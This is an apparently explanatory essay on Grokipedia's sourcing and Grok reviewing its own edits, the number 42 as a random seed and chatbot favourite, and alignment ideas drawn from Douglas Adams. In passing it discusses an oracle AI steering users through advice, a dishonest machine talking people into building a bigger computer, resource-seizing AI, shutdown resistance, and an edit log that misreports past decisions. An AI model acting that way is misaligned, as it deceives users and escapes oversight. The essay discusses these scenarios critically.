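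Researchers disagree about how much Grokipedia relies on scholarship. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's. In *Epistemic Substitution* (2025, updated October 2026), Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert examined 1,000 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics and found that about 27 percent of Wikipedia's citations were to academic work, compared with about 10 percent of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to tweets, personal blogs and similar material was almost five times as high on Grokipedia. The results differ partly because Triedman and Mantzarlis sorted citations by website, so a scholarly book on Google Books did not count as academic. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the work itself, which seems the better method. They also looked at fewer articles and a later version of Grokipedia.

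Neither study checked whether the articles were true. The evidence on accuracy comes largely from people reading about themselves. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in his 5,600-word entry, only seven of them pure inventions. A second entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but thought it dwelt on trivial events and lacked criticism of his work. He also credited Grokipedia with finding details that Wikipedia lacked. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher Renée DiResta described an entry that falsely accused her team of censoring 22 million tweets. In *Grokipedia*, a review of the first version, Sanger, by now a critic of Wikipedia, traced several mistakes to bad sources. People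 are well placed to spot errors about their own lives, but these reports are too few to establish an error rate for six million articles.

Grokipedia's readers can highlight a passage and suggest a change, but they cannot edit the text themselves. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, an experienced Wikipedia editor told Savage (2026) that they then try to persuade the AI to accept it. Grok also suggests changes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports findings from Columbia University's Tow Center that Grok had come to supply more than three-quarters of all suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70 percent of those from people, so it was not approving its own automatically. But a reviewer that shares the writer's blind spots will tend to miss the same mistakes, whereas an h2g2 entry is read by people who may know its subject first-hand, such as former residents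 of a town it describes.

The machine is much faster. In the early months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes. The decisions stopped on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found 13,002 suggestions waiting in their sample, including requests to record SpaceX's June stock-market flotation. Among about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April, none had changed. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September.

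The record of earlier decisions had also changed. Each suggestion was tied to a highlighted passage, and when a mass rewrite in March removed the passages, the log relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected. The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week, and nine later appeared as rejected, although the article seemed to include the requested changes.

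## 42 in machine learning, and Adams's machines in writing on AI alignment

Fans have proposed many hidden meanings for 42, and Adams rejected them. In a newsgroup post of 3 November 1993, which *Douglas Adams’ 42* quotes, he called theories about binary, base thirteen and Tibetan monks "complete nonsense". He wrote that the joke needed "an ordinary, smallish number", and that he had stared into the garden and thought 42 would do.

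The base-13 theory comes from Arthur's Scrabble tiles. Six times nine is 54, which is written as 42 in base 13 (four thirteens plus two). Adams replied that he might be a sorry case, but he didn't write jokes in base 13, according to the fan-written wiki Fandom. His friend Stephen Fry claims to know the full story but plans never to reveal it, the Mail & Guardian reported, so Adams's own account is the best available.

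The Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of hackers' slang, lists 42 among the arbitrary numbers programmers use when they want others to recognise a placeholder.

### 42 as a random seed

Computers usually produce "random" numbers by arithmetic, starting from a number called the random seed. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. With a seed of 1 it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, and with a seed of 2 it gives 13, 4, 7, 6. The sequences look haphazard, but the same seed always produces the same sequence. Real generators are more elaborate but just as repeatable. In an example from scivision.dev's *Python random seed init*, which uses the Python library NumPy, the seed 0 always gives 0.1257, −0.1321 and 0.6404 as the first three draws from a bell curve. Programmers fix the seed so that other people can reproduce their results.

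Any number will do for this purpose, so the choice is mostly a matter of habit. In 2014, R-bloggers' *What are the most common RNG seeds used in R scripts* collected 187 seeds from code that 15 users of the statistical language R had put on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The clear winner was 1, and in-jokes were rare, although the survey's author generally used 42. A later survey, R-bloggers' *Sow the seeds, know the seeds*, had 984 entries. The number 1 appeared 134 times, 123 appeared 60 times and 42 appeared 18 times, which tied it with 1234 for sixth place among the actual numbers. (Many entries were variable names.)

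Both samples are small and cover only R. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) cites several other studies in which programmers relied heavily on 0, 1, 42 and 1234. So 42 is a common seed, but probably not the most common. The post *random* on the programming blog flak introduces 42 with "Some people have read a book."

As a random seed, 42 is no better or worse than other numbers, but relying on any single seed can mislead people in machine learning. Training a neural network typically starts from random settings and takes the examples in a random order, and both depend on the seed. Jones, in *Are random seeds hyperparameters?*, illustrates the effect of the starting point with a program that looks for the lowest point on a curve with two valleys by always moving downhill. With seed 8, the program started on the slope of the deeper valley and found the lowest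 point, but with seed 9 it got stuck in the shallower one.

The choice of seed can change results enough to matter. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried 10,000 seeds on an image-recognition task. Most results were close to the average, but the best and worst differed in accuracy by almost 2 percent, a larger gap than the field usually requires to call an improvement significant. The blog post *Optimal Seeds* (2021) quotes Picard's caveat that the models were below the state of the art because he lacked the resources to train them longer, and that the gap might disappear with more training.

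Researchers who keep adjusting a model until its score rises may just be finding a lucky seed. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) reviewed 85 language-processing papers and judged that 48 used seeds in a risky way, 24 of them by relying on one fixed seed. Someone who always uses 42 isn't picking the luckiest seed, but they still see only one of the results their method could have produced.

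### Why chatbots say 42

Language models also favour 42. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent of calls. Models from five other families had favourites too, but only one of those was 42.

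A model's favourite number can change from one version to the next. A software vendor tested two models, both now old, with 30 calls each. *GPT-4o (2024-11-20) Behavioral Fingerprint* reports that the model answered 42 in 27 calls, while *GPT-4.1 Behavioral Fingerprint* reports 47 in 22 calls and 42 in none.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that a model gives to every number instead of sampling its answers repeatedly. This requires access to the model's internals, so he used small models that anyone can download. He compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. For the range 1 to 100, 42 was the most likely answer in 13 of 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt format, more than any other number. Among the 16 base models, 50 was the most likely answer for four and 42 for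 three.

Instruction tuning made the choices less even in all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare. Jang and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 2, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. It got worse at producing random answers at each stage of instruction tuning. Another model showed no such decline after more training on ordinary text and code. Instruction tuning therefore seems to explain why chatbots choose some numbers so much more often than others, but not why 42 is one of them.

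Adams is the obvious candidate to explain why language models pick 42 when asked for a random number. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 calls to six models and found that their most popular choices between 1 and 100 were 37, 47 and 73. All three are primes, which people tend to think look random, and 37 and 73 are also popular with people. He treated 42 as an exception and attributed it to *The Hitchhiker's Guide*. In one transcript, DeepSeek-R1 proposed 42 as the well-known answer to life, the universe and everything, wrote that this might be "too cliché", and chose 43.

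The transcript shows that the model could connect 42 with Adams, but not that this connection explains other models' answers. Mezha's *AI has a favorite number, and it's not 42* reported that when a researcher asked several chatbots for a number between 1 and 50, most chose 27. If fame alone determined their answers, most should have chosen 42. Models may also have learned 42 from code that uses it as a seed, which would make Adams's influence indirect, and none of these tests separates the two explanations.

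### Oracle AI

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. One proposal in the field, an oracle AI that only answers questions, resembles the fictional Deep Thought. Sarma and Hay (2017) explain in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that an oracle is attractive because it can affect the world only through the person using it.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper that oracles may be safer than other kinds of general AI, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises it, but they didn't think confinement was enough. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites the paper for the point that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with its users'. It could give them advice that leads them to carry out its aims. Even an honest oracle can cause trouble, because a prediction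 may change the outcome. If people hear that a bank will fail, for example, they may withdraw their money and make it fail.

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed using chess to study the problem. A player receives advice from an oracle that may secretly want them to lose. The risk is high enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it. But a player who can recognise some good moves after seeing them might do better by following the advice selectively.

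### A vague question and an uncheckable answer

Writers most often conclude from the scene that the request was too vague. Vardhan draws this lesson directly from Adams in *What a Douglas Adams classic can teach us*, a newspaper-style column from March 2026, arguing that the machine followed its instructions and that the fault lay with people who had never framed their question properly. Vardhan concludes that AI can supply answers, but that humans remain responsible for deciding which problems are worth solving.

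That conclusion fits the story less well than it seems to, because Adams's beings use a computer to find the question as well as the answer. "Badly framed" also covers two problems. Some people know what they want but specify it wrongly, as the Deep Blue team did with king safety, and can correct the mistake once they see the result. Others don't know what they want, so better wording can't help them much.

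Adams's beings are mostly, but not entirely, in the second position. In the novel's version, which a Romanian university's website reprints as *The Answer to Life, The Universe, and Everything* (Adams, 1979), they build the computer because they are fed up with "constant bickering about the meaning of life", and they could have told it so. A machine that understood its users' purpose would have realised that 42 wouldn't stop the bickering, and might have asked what they meant before it started computing.

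In the short story *The Big Question*, Murphy imagines a machine that does take account of purpose. Its two builders are Adams fans who nickname themselves Lunkwill and Fook after the programmers in his story. They blame the fictional Deep Thought's "seemingly useless answer" on a question that wasn't specific, and resolve to word theirs carefully. Their machine, Actual Thought, hardly needs careful wording. When they ask it to design a skyscraper, it also fills in the permit applications without being asked.

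Murphy's story is more interesting on how to check an answer. Engineers reviewing the skyscraper's drawings notice that the safety margins are thinner than usual, so they can ask why. Later the builders ask how humans rank against other species, and Actual Thought replies that the question makes little sense. They dislike the reply but can't show that it is wrong, and Fook says that perhaps they should "default to trusting what it says".

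The machine's past success makes Fook's suggestion tempting but gives it only limited support. People could check the earlier work, and success at designing buildings is weak evidence of good judgement about the place of humans in nature. Alignment researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising an AI on tasks whose results people can't reliably judge. The scene with 42 is an extreme case, because only Deep Thought can check the answer.

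### Musk and the Ultimate Question

Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography, *Elon Musk*, quotes Musk crediting Adams with the idea that finding the question is the hard part, and adding that the answer is relatively easy once you have the question. Musk has since said that humanity should expand "the scope and scale of consciousness" so that it can work out what to ask about the universe. The same lesson comes from Adams's second machine, Earth, whose job is to discover the question.

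Musk is only half right about the story, in which the question takes longer than the answer but neither is easy. A clear question also doesn't always make the answer easy. Chess had fixed rules and a fixed goal for centuries before a computer could beat the world champion.

Chatbot developers already use a modest version of the second machine. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train another model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Like Adams's Earth, this system includes living people. It helps when people can recognize a good answer but can't write down what makes it good, though it helps much less when they can't tell which answer is better, as with 42.

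Musk also based a safety argument on curiosity. When he presented xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and would seek the truth about the universe. He argued that such an AI would favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, replied that month in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan*. His first objection was that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen goal, including curiosity. His second was that the plan would turn out badly even if it worked. He argued that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their experiments usually harm the flies. A curious AI might also learn what it wanted to know about happy humans and move on to a different experiment.

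An AI's interest in people gives it a reason to keep them around, but not a reason to treat them well. This holds even if, as Musk's defenders could say, people are much more varied than fruit flies and would stay interesting for longer. In Adams's novel, for example, the beings who commissioned Earth still want the Ultimate Question after the Vogons destroy the planet. They are curious about Arthur because they suspect that part of the Question is in his brain. They offer to buy the brain, which they would need to remove and dice, and he has to run for his life.

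### An honest machine

The comparison between Deep Thought and dangerous AI has an obvious weakness, because Deep Thought tells the truth, does what its users ask and doesn't try to gain power. It even announces that a greater computer will replace it. Many of the worst fears in alignment research are about AI systems that have their own goals and might deceive people or resist being switched off. Deep Thought has no such goals, so the scene illustrates a badly posed task, and the only damage is a long wait and an embarrassing ceremony.

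The best reply is that the beings cannot know whether the machine is honest. On its word alone, they build a computer the size of a planet and wait another ten million years. A dishonest machine that wanted a larger one built could have made the same speech. An oracle with bad intentions would have to act this way, since it can affect the world only through its users.

A badly posed task could also make a machine dangerous without any malice. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to settle a mathematical problem, the Riemann hypothesis. It turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware for the calculation. Deep Thought, working on life, the universe and everything, would have at least as much use for extra hardware, but Adams didn't write it to expand in this way.

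The reply applies better to the users than to the machine. People who commission a planet based on advice they can't check are in danger, whoever gives the advice. But the scene doesn't show how an AI might come to want something its makers didn't intend, or how its makers could find out.

### The animal that wants to be eaten

Another of Adams's inventions raises the question of whether people should want a perfectly obedient AI at all. In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large animal, bred to want to be eaten and to be able to say so, comes to the table and recommends parts of its own body. Arthur is revolted and asks for a green salad. Zaphod Beeblebrox points out that eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten would be worse.

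The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel quoted the scene in a blog post about "cheerfully suicidal" AI servants. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), he and Mara Garza argued that an AI that had feelings and deserved the same moral consideration as a person should be able to appreciate its own worth and be free to explore values other than those its makers gave it. They rejected the idea of resolving the conflict between using such an AI and treating it well by designing it to enjoy serving people, or dying for them. If its designers had made it undervalue itself, its agreement to a sacrifice would count for little.

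Steve Petersen defended willing robot servants in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). He argued that if a robot truly wants to do the laundry, then doing the laundry is good for it, and its makers haven't wronged it by giving it that desire. People don't choose their basic desires either. Adam Bales argued in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing an AI with moral status to be a willing servant would violate its autonomy. The disagreement matters only if AI systems can have moral status, which is unsettled. If they can, it could be wrong to make a system that wants what its users want, even if the system is well aligned.
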